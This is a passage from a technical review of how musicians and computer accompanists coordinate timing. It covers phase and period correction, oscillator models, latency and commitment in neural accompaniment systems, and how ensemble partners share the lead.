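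They then measured two internationally known quartets. Each played the same short passage of Haydn 15 times, with a microphone attached to every instrument. The passage has 48 notes, played at about five a second, and the four parts move in the same rhythm almost throughout, so the team could measure the timing gaps between players on nearly every note. To make sure there were gaps to correct, they asked the musicians to vary their phrasing each time without rehearsing or discussing it.

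The average gain was 0.185 in the first quartet and 0.227 in the second. Both were reliably below 0.25, but by the formula above, and treating the gains as equal, the shortfall would widen the spread of the gaps by only about 4 percent in the first quartet and less than 1 percent in the second. A wide range of gains would have kept the spread nearly as small, which weakens any claim that the musicians were finding the optimum.

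The two quartets shared the lead differently, though the averages don't show it. In the first quartet, the first violinist had a gain of 0.113, compared with 0.208 for the other players, and played about 12 milliseconds ahead of them. In the second, the gains were nearly equal, at 0.231 for the first violinist and 0.226 for the others, and the first violinist was only 3 milliseconds ahead. Wing and colleagues compare the first quartet's style to autocracy and the second's to democracy.

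Even the autocratic violinist followed the others a good deal. If each player corrects equally towards all the others, extending the two-player calculation to four gives her about 38 percent of the lead, compared with an equal share of 25 percent. Her true share was probably somewhat higher, since the others corrected most strongly towards her. Still, a designer who models a "leader" as a player with zero gain is building a system that adjusts less than this violinist did.

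A high gain does not always mean deference, either. In both quartets the cellist adjusted to the others more than they adjusted to the cellist, although musicians often think of the cello as a small ensemble's rhythmic foundation. One of the researchers, a professional cellist, suggests that the player may have been catching up after the part's awkward leaps across the strings.

The equation accounted for 33.8 percent of the variance in the first quartet's asynchronies and 14.1 percent in the second's. Part of that fit comes from estimating 12 gains from a short passage, since the same procedure still accounted for 10.4 and 3.9 percent after the team shuffled the order of the notes. A low percentage can also mean that the players correct well. When they correct by exactly the best amount, the multiplier is zero, so the last gap doesn't help predict the next and the equation accounts for none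 of the variance. The second quartet was closer to that point than the first.

These players also seem to have corrected their timing by the very next note, 191 milliseconds later, since allowing each correction to continue onto a second note improved the fit by only about 2 percentage points. A machine that corrects as quickly has less than a fifth of a second to detect its partner's note, work out the gap and retime its own next note.

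### Partners who cannot adjust

*Phase correction in violin ensemble performance* tested whether people correct their timing more strongly when a partner does not correct at all, which would be convenient for designers. Nine amateur violinists each played a Haydn melody alone in a cubicle while hearing two other violinists over headphones, one playing the same melody and the other an accompaniment. The accompaniment was always recorded, while the other violinist's melody was live in half the trials and recorded in the rest.

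When both partners were recordings, only the participant could correct anything. To play as closely in time as possible, the participant would have needed gains towards the two partners that summed to 1. But the average gain was 0.20 per partner, and it did not reliably increase when the melody was recorded. Two gains of 0.20 sum to 0.4, so about 60 percent of each gap would have remained at the next note.

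The participants may not have known that they needed to compensate. After each trial they said whether the melody player was live, and they were right 60.5 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. People may also make these corrections too automatically to adapt them to the partner. With only nine violinists, the experiment could have missed a modest increase in correction, and some individuals appeared to correct more strongly towards a recorded accompaniment with a complex rhythm.

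The rhythm had a clearer effect. In half the trials the accompaniment played a cross-rhythm, with six pulses to the bar against the melody's four. When the melody was live, eight of the nine participants corrected less towards the accompaniment under the cross-rhythm than under the simple rhythm. A person's gain evidently depends on how easily they can compare their partner's notes with their own, so a machine that plays a busy, syncopated part will probably get less help from a human partner in staying together.

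Participants also rated live melody players as a more positive influence on their playing than recorded ones, even though they could barely tell the two apart. People may benefit from a responsive partner without noticing that it is responsive. If a machine keeps a fixed tempo, it is safer to assume that the person won't make up for its lack of adjustment.

### Setting the machine's gain

An experimenter can only estimate the gains of two human partners afterwards, but can set the gain of a computer partner directly. Repp and Keller did this in *Sensorimotor synchronization with adaptively timed sequences* (2008), where the computer adjusted the timing of its tones to the participants' taps. Their results suggest that people kept a fixed gain while the computer was cooperative and changed their strategy when it was not.

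van der Steen and Keller (2013), in *The ADaptation and Anticipation Model (ADAM) of sensorimotor synchronization*, explain what those words mean. A cooperative computer moved each tone a small or moderate fraction of the way towards the person's tapping. An uncooperative one moved its tones away from it. A recording does neither, which may be why it did not provoke the violinists into changing anything.

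For a fixed human gain, the equation gives the best machine gain. Studies of tapping typically find human gains between 0.2 and 0.8, according to van der Steen and Keller. With a human gain of 0.5, the best machine gain is also 0.5. A machine that corrects the whole gap brings the sum of the two gains to 1.5. The spread is then no better than with a plain metronome, where the sum is 0.5.

Experiments largely support this. In *Being and feeling in sync with an adaptive virtual partner*, Fairhurst, Janata and Keller (2013) scanned the brains of people tapping with a computer of this kind. People kept closer to the computer's beat at gains of 0.25 and 0.5 than they did with a fixed metronome, but gains of 0.75 and 1 made synchronization worse. The scans may explain why too much adjustment is unpleasant to work with. An overly adaptive partner engaged areas at the side of the right frontal lobe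 that researchers associate with effortful control, whereas an easier partner engaged midline areas and areas involved in planning movement.

Fink, Alexander and Janata (2022), in *The Groove Enhancement Machine (GEM)*, repeated the behavioural part of this experiment with cheap microcontrollers and then extended it to groups. In the first two of their five experiments, one person tapped along with a metronome that started at two beats a second. The taps were silent in one version and played a woodblock sound in the other. The table compares the change in spread, relative to a fixed metronome, with the equation's prediction for a human gain of 0.5.

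| Machine gain | Predicted change in spread | Silent taps (15 people) | Audible taps (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −11% | −8.1 ms | −3.9 ms |
| 0.5 | −13% | −6.6 ms | −4.3 ms |
| 0.75 | −11% | no reliable change | −3.8 ms |
| 1 | 0% | no reliable change | no reliable change |

The equation matches the audible version very well for something so simple. With silent taps, the benefit disappears sooner. That would happen if those participants had gains above 0.5, but the experiment did not estimate their gains.

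In the other three experiments, four people tapped together and the metronome adjusted to their average asynchrony. A gain of 0.35 reduced the spread every time, by 6 to 14 milliseconds. When people could hear their own taps, or everyone's, even a gain of 1 helped. Musical background made little difference to the benefit, which suggests that a designer can start with a moderate gain without first measuring the user's skill.

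People often did not enjoy the highest gain that improved timing. Fink and colleagues combined ratings of groove, felt synchrony, liking and ease into a single enjoyment score. In the first experiment, a gain of 0.5 tightened the timing but lowered enjoyment. In the last, where everyone could hear everyone else, gains of 0.7 and 1 kept the timing spread about 13 milliseconds below that of a fixed metronome, but enjoyment still fell. A developer who tunes an accompanist only to minimise asynchrony may therefore make it adjust more than its partner likes. Gains of 0.25 to 0.35 never lowered enjoyment in the five experiments, and they produced most of the improvement in timing.

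### When the tempo itself changes

A partner that only corrects phase shifts its next note but doesn't change its internal beat. Suppose the pianist slows from 500 to 525 milliseconds a beat and doesn't adapt to the accompanist. An accompanist with a gain of 0.5 and a fixed internal beat of 500 milliseconds will end up playing every note 50 milliseconds early, because it corrects half the gap on each beat and must add 25 milliseconds to match the pianist's tempo.

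ADAM, the model that van der Steen and Keller introduced, therefore adds period correction, which changes the internal beat as well. If *G* is the person's latest note time minus the machine's, *α* the gain for phase and *β* the gain for period, then

next note = last note + *T* + (*α* + *β*)*G*  
new *T* = old *T* + *βG*

If *α* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.1 when the pianist slows down, the gap peaks at about 37 milliseconds on the third beat, drops below 20 by the seventh and then keeps closing.

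The drawback of period correction is that the machine no longer holds a tempo of its own. It gradually adopts whatever tempo the person plays, and nothing in it resists a slow drift. In the first worked example, the machine's own interval stayed at 520 milliseconds, so it kept pulling the pair gently toward that tempo. van der Steen and Keller report that people who tapped with a computer that used period correction had to take responsibility for the tempo themselves. The loop in which ACCompanion and its pianist kept slowing each other down looks like the same problem, with neither partner holding the tempo.

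People correct phase automatically, even when they don't notice the error. Correcting the period takes attention and depends on noticing that the tempo has changed. If a machine speeds up slightly, its partner's notes should therefore shift towards its own well before the partner adopts the new tempo.

A gradual slowdown is even harder to follow. If each of the pianist's beats is 10 milliseconds longer than the last, an accompanist with only phase correction at 0.5 drifts another 20 milliseconds out of time with every beat. Adding period correction at 0.1 stops the gap from growing but leaves it at 100 milliseconds. To remove it, the accompanist has to predict that the next beat will be longer again.

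ADAM does this by fitting a straight line to the person's last three or more intervals and extending it by one. From intervals of 510, 520 and 530 milliseconds, it predicts 540, so the machine can play on time. People do something similar to varying degrees. In tapping experiments that van der Steen and Keller review, some people matched the current interval of a changing tempo, while others matched the previous one. Those who predicted more also kept better time with computers and each other, and tended to have more musical experience.

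Prediction increases the timing error that results from mistaking a single late note for a change in tempo. Suppose the pianist plays intervals of 500, 500 and 525 milliseconds, and the last is a slip. The fitted line predicts 533 milliseconds for the next interval. But the pianist plays 475 to return to the old beat, so an accompanist that follows the prediction arrives 58 milliseconds late. Fitting the line to six intervals instead of three reduces the error to 42 milliseconds but slows the response to real tempo changes.

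As a safeguard, ADAM compares the note it plans to play, based on its correction rules, with the note it predicts the person will play. If the two are close enough, it plays as planned. Otherwise it uses either the corrected or the predicted interval, whichever the experimenter has set as the default. The paper doesn't test this design in a new experiment on people, so it leaves open how large the tolerance should be and which default works better. Later neural systems learn to predict from recorded music, but they also need a way to set how much they rely on their predictions.

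### An accompanist made of oscillators

In the phase correction model, players adjust once per note. An alternative approach treats each player as an oscillator, like a rotating clock hand, that the others continuously pull towards their own positions. In the Kuramoto model, a standard version of this approach, the pull depends on the sine of the angle between two hands. When the angle is small, the pull behaves much like a correction gain, but it stops growing once the hands are a quarter of a cycle apart.

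*A Kuramoto model of self-other integration across interpersonal synchronization strategies* represents each of two people as a pair of linked oscillators. The links within each person control how strongly they hold to their own beat, and the links between people control how strongly they attend to the other's. When the links between people are strong and those within each person are weak, the two adapt to each other. When the links within each person are strong and those between people are weak, each keeps their own time, a pattern called "leading-leading". When the balance differs between the two people, one leads and the other follows. The phase correction model roughly reproduces mutual adaptation with two moderate gains, leading-leading with two small gains, and leading and following with one of each. It also shows that two leaders can stay together only if their preferred tempos are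 almost identical.

In *Real-time piano accompaniment model trained on and evaluated according to human ensemble*, Armstrong, Hung and colleagues (2024) built an accompaniment program from three oscillators. The first follows the pianist's notes and influences the second, the second and third influence each other, and the program extrapolates from the third to schedule its own notes. Each time the pianist plays, the program waits a tenth of a second to mimic human reaction time, then reschedules everything it hasn't yet played. The team chose these settings to match recordings of 20 people doing the same job, because they wanted the program to accompany like a human rather than synchronise perfectly.

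The team tested the program on 12 pianists in 80 trials. An experimenter sat out of sight at a second keyboard and either played the other part or pretended to while the program played it. The average gap between notes meant to coincide was smaller with the program in all three pieces, at 66, 42 and 25 milliseconds, against 87, 51 and 48 with the human. The comparison slightly favors the program because the team left out trials in which the computer lagged unusually badly. Players were right 59 percent of the time when guessing whether their partner was human, but only 33 percent of the time in the Bach–Gounod "Ave Maria", where the program played the slow melody.

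Players often said that their partner was slowing them down. Armstrong and colleagues suspect equipment delays, which totalled about 15 milliseconds on average and occasionally exceeded 100. Under the phase correction model, a small delay could have this effect. The pianist hears each of the program's notes slightly late and waits a little. A program that takes its tempo from the pianist then treats the longer beat as the new tempo. This slowing would not show up in an average gap of 25 milliseconds, because two partners can slow down together while staying synchronised.

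The same group later connected the system to a copy of itself in *Real-time piano accompaniment system performing with itself* (Armstrong, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Each program adjusts its tempo to the notes it receives and has no information about whether a person or a machine played them. The experiments vary the starting tempos and how reactive each program is.

In the phase correction model, a gain that suits a human partner can be wrong when two machines are paired. A machine gain of 0.75 is ideal with a person whose gain is 0.25, because the gains sum to 1. Two machines with gains of 0.75 sum to 1.5, so they overshoot by half of every gap, and two with gains of 1 never settle. Running a program against itself is an easy way to expose this instability, but it can't show which gain is right for a person.

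### What the equation leaves out

The phase correction model treats every gap as an error, but musicians create some gaps on purpose. The first violinist who played 12 milliseconds ahead may have been bringing out the melody. A machine can allow for a habit like that by correcting towards a gap of 12 milliseconds instead of zero, if it can learn the habit.

Expressive timing within a phrase is harder to accommodate. Wing and colleagues quote the cellist of the Guarneri Quartet, who said that when one player takes a small liberty, the others go along with it. If the pianist's late note is an expressive stretch, going along with it means a phase gain of 1. A slip calls for a gain of 0, and a new tempo calls for period correction. A single fixed gain is a compromise between these cases.

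Suppose the accompanist cannot tell whether a delay *d* is a slip or a stretch, the probability of a stretch is *p*, and the pianist doesn't adapt. If the accompanist corrects a fraction *a* of the delay, it will play the next beat *ad* too late after a slip and (1 − *a*)*d* too early after a stretch. The average squared gap is smallest when *a* equals *p*, so an accompanist that estimates a 30 percent chance that a delay will last should correct about 30 percent of it.

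The same reasoning applies to motor noise, the variation in timing that comes from movement. If a violinist's internal beat is right but the bow arrives late, the next note is unaffected, so the delay behaves like a slip. Variation in the internal beat itself shifts every later note, like a stretch. The more of the variation comes from motor noise, the less a partner should correct. Wing and colleagues calculate that motor noise amounting to about 20 percent of the variance in asynchrony would account for their quartets' low gains. In *Phase correction in violin ensemble performance*, motor variance was about half the variance of the internal beat, which may partly explain why the amateurs corrected so little.

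A computer plays with steady timing, but it makes errors in detecting when the pianist's notes occur. If it places a note 30 milliseconds too late, it measures a gap that doesn't exist and won't show up at the next note. An accompaniment program that works from sound should therefore use a lower gain than one connected to a digital keyboard, unless it can average over several notes.

Finally, the model applies only where two players' notes are meant to coincide. Even in the Haydn passage, Wing and colleagues had to leave out the last few notes, because only the first violin has an ornament there. In the violin experiment, researchers had to interpolate imaginary notes to compare the cross-rhythm with the melody. When someone misses a tap, the Groove Enhancement Machine counts the gap as zero and plays the next beat at its default interval, which is sensible for a missing beat or a short rest.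 Freely timed music may have no default interval to return to, and an oscillator has the same problem because it also needs a cycle. Two improvisers playing without a pulse can still respond to each other's phrases, loudness and density, but neither has a timing gap to correct.

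## Acting before the partner does: prediction, delay and commitment

A player has to hear a timing gap before reducing it, so the correction always comes at least one note late. An accompanist that waited for each of the pianist's notes before playing its own would be late every time, because capturing a sound, working out a response and playing it all take time. Two partners can therefore play together only if at least one of them decides what to play before hearing the other.

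### The delay budget

Pasini, Nistal and colleagues (2026), in *LiveBand*, built a neural network that listens to a mix of instruments and generates one more. It processes audio in frames of 93 milliseconds, and the team timed each step on a consumer graphics card. Their figures give this budget for the time between a pianist's note and its first effect on the accompaniment:

| Step | Time (ms) |
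|---|---|
| Waiting for the current frame of input to end | 0–93 |
| Generating a frame of accompaniment | 26 |
| Turning it into sound | 18 |
| Safety margin for slow frames | 49 |
| Total | 93–186 |

Sound equipment adds more delay, about 15 milliseconds on average in Armstrong and colleagues' piano duets. A network adds much more. In *Real-Time Language Model Jamming*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured a base round-trip delay of about 100 milliseconds to a computer on the same wireless network and about 150 milliseconds to a rented cloud server.

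Musicians need a far shorter delay than LiveBand's 93 to 186 milliseconds, since 10 to 40 milliseconds is enough to disturb pianists. Faster chips would help only a little, because generating the music and turning it into sound take just 44 milliseconds of that delay. People can't react within 10 to 40 milliseconds either, so drummers who are typically 17 milliseconds apart must be predicting.

### Lookahead and commitment

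A system that predicts has to plan. Its lookahead is how far the plan extends, and its commitment is the part of the plan it can no longer change. A long lookahead does little harm if the system keeps revising the plan, but a long commitment makes it unresponsive. Delay also imposes commitment. If a server takes two beats to reply, the next two beats will follow the old plan, whatever the designer intended.

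Suppose an accompanist is playing with a pianist at 120 beats a minute, so each beat lasts 500 milliseconds. On the first beat of a bar, the pianist changes key or slows down by 5 percent. Even if the accompanist detects the change at once, it still has to play whatever it has already committed to.

| Commitment | Duration | Further beats in the old key | How early the last committed note is if the pianist slows down |
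|---|---|---|---|
| 1 beat | 0.5 s | 1 | 25 ms |
| 2 beats | 1 s | 2 | 50 ms |
| 4 beats | 2 s | 4 | 100 ms |

In return, the accompanist can keep playing through an interruption that lasts no longer than its commitment. One beat is enough to cover the usual trip to a cloud server, and four beats would cover a two-second network failure. But a longer commitment requires more correct predictions in a row. If the accompanist predicts each beat correctly 90 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets every beat right in 81 percent of two-beat commitments and 66 percent of four-beat commitments. The last figure is probably too high, because more distant beats are harder to predict.

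Zheng and colleagues worked out how short the plan can be for a given delay. Their system, StreamMUSE, takes a melody from a keyboard and generates an accompaniment in steps of a sixteenth note, which is 125 milliseconds at this tempo. It requests new music every *I* steps, and each reply covers *L* steps. If *R* is the time a slow reply takes, rounded up to whole steps, then

*I* ≥ *R* and *L* ≥ *I* + *R*.

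The first condition stops requests from piling up, and the second ensures that the old plan lasts until the new one arrives. Together they require each reply to cover at least twice the round trip. If a slow reply takes 190 milliseconds, *R* is 2, so the system can request new music every two steps and needs at least four steps of music in each reply. The designer can't add a large safety margin, because longer replies take longer to generate.

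The team tested different settings on 64 pieces. When the whole system ran on one machine, requesting three steps of music at every step meant it had music ready 99.5 percent of the time. Over the wireless network, this setting required faster responses than the connection allowed, and the system had music ready only 38 percent of the time. Requesting five steps at every second step raised this to 95 percent but made the system less responsive.

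### ReaLJam and the visible plan

*ReaLJam* (Scarlatos, Wu and colleagues) also lets the musician see what the agent plans to play. The musician plays a melody and the agent adds chords. The agent is a Transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, and its developers refined it with reinforcement learning. It runs on a server, while the musician plays through a web page.

The web page sends the server the melody and chords so far, and the chords it hasn't played yet. The server keeps the committed chords and predicts the melody the musician will play over them. It then generates new chords and predicts the melody up to the end of the lookahead. The web page replaces the old uncommitted chords with the new ones and immediately sends another request. Most replies arrive within 100 milliseconds, and if one is late, the web page keeps playing the chords it already has.

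Upcoming chords fall down the screen towards a picture of a keyboard, as in the game *Guitar Hero*. Committed chords are solid and provisional ones are semi-transparent, so the musician can tell which may still change.

ReaLJam predicts harmony but avoids one of an accompanist's hardest problems, following the musician's tempo, by keeping the tempo fixed. The web page times each chord from the start of the session, using the tempo the musician has chosen. If the musician slows down, the chords continue at the chosen tempo, so the musician alone is responsible for staying in time.

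Six musicians with piano and improvising experience tried the system in hour-long sessions. Each played a 45-second baseline performance with a lookahead and commitment of four beats, then eight more with one setting changed each time, and a final one with settings they chose. When rating the system at its best, they gave it an average of 4.3 out of 5 for enjoyment and 3.5 for musical interest, but only 2.7 for both how well it adapted and how much control they felt. Several said it had little sense of song structure, such as a four-bar pattern.

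The musicians disagreed on the best commitment length. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference over the four-beat baseline, a two-beat commitment averaged 0.08 and no commitment averaged 0.21. For the last performance, three musicians chose no commitment and one chose two beats. One liked having chords generated "just in time", while another felt that the agent was interfering with their playing by changing chords unpredictably. With no commitment, the agent often switched chords rapidly as it revised its plan. Six people making one comparison each can't establish a best value, but their disagreement is a good reason to let users adjust the length.

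Five of the six found the performance more musically interesting when the upcoming chords were hidden, but five of the six chose to have them displayed in the last performance. They seem to have enjoyed being surprised but preferred to know what was coming.

Listening before playing also helped. The agent's opening chord almost always fitted the melody when it stayed silent for the first eight beats, and almost always clashed when it didn't.

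### What working ahead does to quality

ReaLJam generates chord symbols, which are far simpler than audio. *Streaming Generation for Music Accompaniment* (Wu, Wang and colleagues) tested models that generate audio instead. The team trained a series of models on 145 hours of synthesised multi-track music, varying how much input each model had received when it began to generate and how much it generated at a time.

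A model that plays live has to start generating its part before it hears the music it will accompany, early enough to cover the system's whole delay plus a safety margin. It also has to generate each chunk of audio faster than the chunk plays. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* points out that this model, which uses 50 frames for each second of audio, would need about 50 passes through the network every second to play in real time. The team studied only the first requirement, by simulating the stream on recordings.

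The table gives scores from a separate neural network that rates how well two recordings fit together. For comparison, the real accompaniments scored 61.3 and randomly chosen ones 47.9.

| Latest input the model has heard | Coherence |
|---|---|
| 1 second before the moment it is generating | 50.3 |
| 0.1 seconds before | 50.8 |
| Right up to that moment | 52.3 |
| 0.1 seconds after | 55.0 |
| 1 second after | 55.6 |
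| The whole recording (best offline model) | 60.4 |

The first tenth of a second of future input improves the score more than the next four seconds do, but a live system can never have it. The models that worked ahead barely beat random accompaniment because they had learned to continue their own part without using their partner's. When a model worked 0.2 seconds or more ahead, replacing its input with an unrelated recording made no difference to the score.

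Longer chunks made this worse. If a model works 0.1 seconds ahead and generates two seconds at a time, the end of each chunk is 2.1 seconds beyond the last sound it received. A long chunk also commits the model to what it has generated, since it takes in no new input until it starts the next chunk.

Pasini and colleagues argue that the problem is the training method, not the task. The earlier models learned to predict each frame of a finished recording. LiveBand learned from a second network that judged whole accompaniments, so a small timing error that the model soon corrected did little harm. On the same kind of coherence score, LiveBand reached 65.2 with no lead time, 65.1 when working 0.1 seconds ahead and 64.3 when working one second ahead, while the real accompaniments scored 65.2. In a listening test that 19 people completed, LiveBand's accompaniments averaged 3.4 out of 5 for fit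 with the music, compared with 2.2 for the earlier model's and 4.1 for the real ones.

LiveBand's margin over the earlier model may be less certain than it looks. The scores Pasini and colleagues report for that model, 59.7 and 54.4, almost match those Wu's team obtained before fixing a bug in their data (59.7 and 54.5), so the comparison may involve an older version of the model. LiveBand's own scores don't depend on this and are good evidence that a model can work ahead while still responding to its partner.

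These scores are weaker evidence that LiveBand could respond to a pianist, because the test used recordings. An average score also hides the mistakes a model makes by committing early. Most music continues much as it began, so a model working a second ahead can score well. At 120 beats a minute, though, it will miss the first two beats of any change. LiveBand scored slightly higher than the real accompaniments for matching the beat, at 0.64 against 0.60, which suggests that cautious playing in time with the band scores well on this measure.

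### Live audio models

Magenta RealTime and Lyria RealTime generate music that a person steers with prompts and controls, rather than accompanying a player. Both take new instructions only at the start of each two-second chunk, and according to *DEMON*, Lyria RealTime doesn't revise audio it has already committed to. Magenta, Google's music AI group, reports a total delay of about three seconds for Magenta RealTime, which is six beats at 120 beats a minute.

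*Live Music Models* describes a way for a musician to play along with a model's live output. The program mixes the musician's sound into the last ten seconds of that output, and the model continues from the mixture. But the musician's playing takes several seconds to reach the model, so it is missing from the end of those ten seconds, the part that influences the model most. If the music repeats, the program can fill the gap with what the musician played one loop earlier, in effect predicting that the musician will play the same thing again. This works only at a fixed tempo, and anything new the musician plays takes effect one loop late.

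Five music enthusiasts who tried Lyria RealTime felt they could steer the music broadly but not precisely. One described it as "guiding and the model is meeting you half way". That level of control is reasonable for generating a changing background, but a pianist needs faster responses from an accompanist.

Magenta RealTime 2, released in June 2026, runs on a laptop and takes notes directly from a musical keyboard. It generates audio in 40-millisecond frames instead of two-second chunks. Magenta gives its control delay as about 200 milliseconds, which is about a fifteenth of the first version's. The frame accounts for a fifth of this delay, and computing and audio buffering account for most of the rest. The delay is still two fifths of a beat at 120 beats a minute. Magenta found that players couldn't usefully trigger individual drum hits with such a delay, so the model only lets them switch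 drums on or off. To make a note sound on the beat, a player has to predict the beat and press the key about 200 milliseconds early. Magenta plans to add live audio input for jamming.

Other groups face the same limit. *Live Music Diffusion Models* (2026) adapts open audio generators to stream on consumer hardware. Musicians who tried them consistently said that shorter delays would make interaction more flexible, but the team expects that generating audio in blocks shorter than a second will need further technical advances. Google DeepMind's *Lyria 3.5*, the newest model in the company's other family of music generators, is for composing songs, where a delay of a few seconds matters much less.

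### Predicting or tracking

As the tapping experiments showed, some people predict a changing tempo and others only track it, one beat late. To measure this, psychologists compare the intervals between a person's taps with the intervals between the clicks of a metronome that keeps changing tempo. The prediction-tracking ratio is

correlation with the current interval / correlation with the previous interval.

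A ratio above 1 indicates prediction and a ratio below 1 indicates tracking. If the metronome's intervals lengthen and shorten in a smooth wave that repeats every eight beats, neighbouring intervals have a correlation of 0.71. A perfect predictor then has a ratio of 1.41 (1/0.71), and a perfect tracker has a ratio of 0.71. If the wave takes 32 beats, the two ratios are 1.02 and 0.98, which would be almost impossible to tell apart in noisy human tapping. The ratio is therefore informative only when the tempo changes fairly quickly, and values from different tempo patterns are not comparable.

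The ratio is harder to interpret in a real duet. Two pianists who both slow down at a marking in the score will match each other's current intervals even if neither is predicting the other. Dumas and Fairhurst (2021), in *Reciprocity and alignment*, call this similarity spurious coupling, because it comes from shared input and involves no exchange of information. A pianist's intervals may also match the accompanist's because the accompanist is predicting the pianist.

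A metronome avoids both problems because it has a fixed script and never reacts. An evaluator can test an accompaniment program the same way, by playing it a recording with tempo changes that aren't in the program's score. A program that only corrects its timing after each note should count as a tracker, however small its average gap.

### When a forecast becomes a lead

A forecast about a live partner can also cause the behaviour it predicts. Suppose a pianist intends to play beats of 500 milliseconds and corrects a quarter of each timing gap with the accompanist. The accompanist wrongly predicts that the pianist is about to shorten the beats to 480 milliseconds, and plays at that tempo without adjusting. Its first note is 20 milliseconds early. Under the phase correction model, the pianist's beats then last 500, 495, 491 and 488 milliseconds, and continue towards 480.

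After four beats, the forecast error has shrunk from 20 milliseconds to 8 because the pianist has unintentionally sped up to match the accompaniment program. The program is therefore leading, even if its designer only wanted it to predict. The effect is stronger when the program gives more weight to its forecast, because it then adjusts less to the pianist.

A person could realistically correct a quarter of each gap, since the amateur violinists corrected about a fifth towards each recorded partner. But that experiment didn't test how people respond when a confident machine plays early by design, and a pianist who notices the rushing may resist it.

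Harmony can work the same way. A musician who sees ReaLJam's next chord before it sounds can choose melody notes that fit it, so the agent's prediction of the melody may be correct partly because the musician saw the chord. One participant had trouble coordinating their melody with the chords when the display was off, which suggests that they had been following it. A committed chord on the screen works much like an instruction, but the musician has less reason to follow a semi-transparent one, which can still change.

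An evaluator could distinguish predicting the pianist from leading the pianist by muting the accompaniment program for a few bars, hiding its display and continuing to record its forecasts. If the forecasts become much less accurate, some of the program's apparent skill at prediction came from the pianist following it.

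## Deciding who leads and signalling a change of lead

A program built only to predict a pianist's playing can end up leading, because the pianist adjusts to its mistakes. Partners can also choose deliberately who leads. One can lead throughout, or they can take turns on a schedule. They can give the lead to whoever has the most suitable part or the best information, or have no leader and adjust to each other. Most of the evidence on these four arrangements comes from pairs and string quartets, and it depends on a method for determining who followed whom.

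### Telling who followed whom

Suppose two players are exactly together until one accidentally shortens a beat by 20 milliseconds. If each then corrects half the gap, the early player makes the next beat 10 milliseconds longer than usual and the other makes it 10 milliseconds shorter. The second player's short beat echoes the first player's previous one. If only one player corrects, only that player's beats echo the partner's.

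Researchers therefore correlate each player's beat lengths with the partner's current and previous ones. The phase correction model predicts these values when both players have equally noisy timing and the tempo is steady:

| Gain of player 1 | Gain of player 2 | 2 echoes 1 | 1 echoes 2 | Same beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.16 | −0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
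| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.03 |

The first row shows a fixed leader, the second a leader who listens, the third a pair without a leader, and the last a pair who almost ignore each other.

An echo between two performers does not prove that one influenced the other, and neither do matching intervals. In a group, both may be responding to a third performer, as Proutskova (2026) points out in *Beyond Call and Response*.

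### A fixed leader

Assigning a leader changes people's timing less than one might expect. In *Synchronization of Timing and Motion*, Goebl and Palmer (2009) recorded eight pairs of highly trained pianists. Each pair sat at one keyboard, and each pianist played a single line with the right hand. The pianist with the upper line was the leader, and the two swapped halfway through the session. The keyboard was silent, so the experimenters could choose what each pianist heard over headphones.

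When both pianists heard both parts, each echoed the other's beats to the same extent, whatever their roles. When only the follower could hear the other pianist, the follower tracked the leader but the leader did not track the follower, and when neither could hear the other, there was no tracking. The pianists said afterwards that they generally preferred cooperation to strict roles.

A second measure in the same experiment seems to suggest instead that only the followers were adjusting. Their beat lengths varied by 4.4 percent and the leaders' by 3.5 percent. When playing alone, both groups varied by 3.5 percent. But the averages for playing together appear to include the trials in which only the follower could hear the partner, so they probably exaggerate the difference in ordinary playing.

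The best argument for a fixed leader is that a predictable leader is easy to follow. In one experiment in *Reciprocal information flow and role distribution support joint action coordination*, leaders received no information about their followers and moved the same way throughout. The followers adapted by speeding up at corners, slowing on the straights and cutting corners. They kept as close to their leaders as pairs in another of the experiments did, although a further statistical test found no strong evidence that the two results were equal.

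People who have to lead also seem to make themselves easier to predict. In *Empathic perspective taking promotes interpersonal coordination through music*, pairs made music by turning electronic music boxes, and the leaders generally became more regular. In pairs who were good at taking another person's perspective, followers lagged by an average of 16 degrees, compared with 57 degrees in the other pairs. Individuals varied widely, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

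The simulated leader in *A Kuramoto model of self-other integration across interpersonal synchronization strategies* gave its partner's beat about as much weight as its own. With more than one follower, whether a leader should listen may depend on whether the followers can hear each other. In *Cross-feedback with Partner Contributes to Performance Accuracy in Finger-tapping Rhythm Synchronization* (Ogata, Katayama and Ota, 2019), six groups of three people tapped a beat every 700 milliseconds, with one leading and two following. Hearing the followers made the leader's tempo steadier if the followers could also hear each other, but less steady if they could not. Two followers who are out of time with each other presumably give the leader conflicting corrections.

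Ogata and colleagues conclude that ensemble players should attend strongly to the leader and less to one another. Their participants only tapped a steady beat, so the advice may not suit music in which the leader keeps changing.

### Taking turns on a schedule

Jazz musicians often trade solos of four bars each, so everyone knows when the lead will change and nobody has to detect or signal it. None of these experiments compares a fixed schedule like this with the other arrangements, so the case for it is mostly practical.

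A schedule works only if the partners agree on where they are in it, and they can keep time together without agreeing. Heggli, Konvalinka and colleagues (2019), in *Musical interaction is influenced by underlying predictive models and musical expertise*, tested 22 skilled musicians in 11 pairs. Both partners tapped every 500 milliseconds. In some trials, one partner counted the taps as four beats in a two-second bar, while the other felt them as three notes spread across four faster beats in a 1.5-second bar. The musicians believed they were always playing the same rhythm.

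Pairs who were counting differently were less well synchronised at the start of a trial but recovered quickly. After that, a listener would have heard little sign of the disagreement in their taps. If two such partners had agreed to swap the lead every two bars, one would have handed it over after three seconds and the other after four. A machine that trades solos with a pianist therefore has to count bars the same way the pianist does, as well as track the beat.

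With a schedule, the lead also changes regardless of what is happening in the music. The pianist may be in the middle of an idea when the fourth bar ends, or may have run out of ideas in the second.

### Letting the part or the information decide

Goebl and Palmer also varied how many notes each pianist had. In one piece both had the same number, and in the others one pianist played two notes for each of the partner's. When the pianists could not hear each other, whoever had more notes played clearly ahead, probably because people tend to rush when they divide a beat into smaller notes. An earlier study that Goebl and Palmer cite found that they rushed by 3 to 5 percent of the beat. When the pianists could hear each other normally, having more notes no longer had this effect.

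When only the follower could hear both parts, the number of notes had a different effect. Followers stayed closest to a leader who had twice as many notes as they did, and strayed furthest from one who had half as many. A busy part gives a partner more frequent timing information, which is a practical reason to let it set the tempo. An accompanist playing running notes under a slow melody gets few timing cues and has to place many notes between them.

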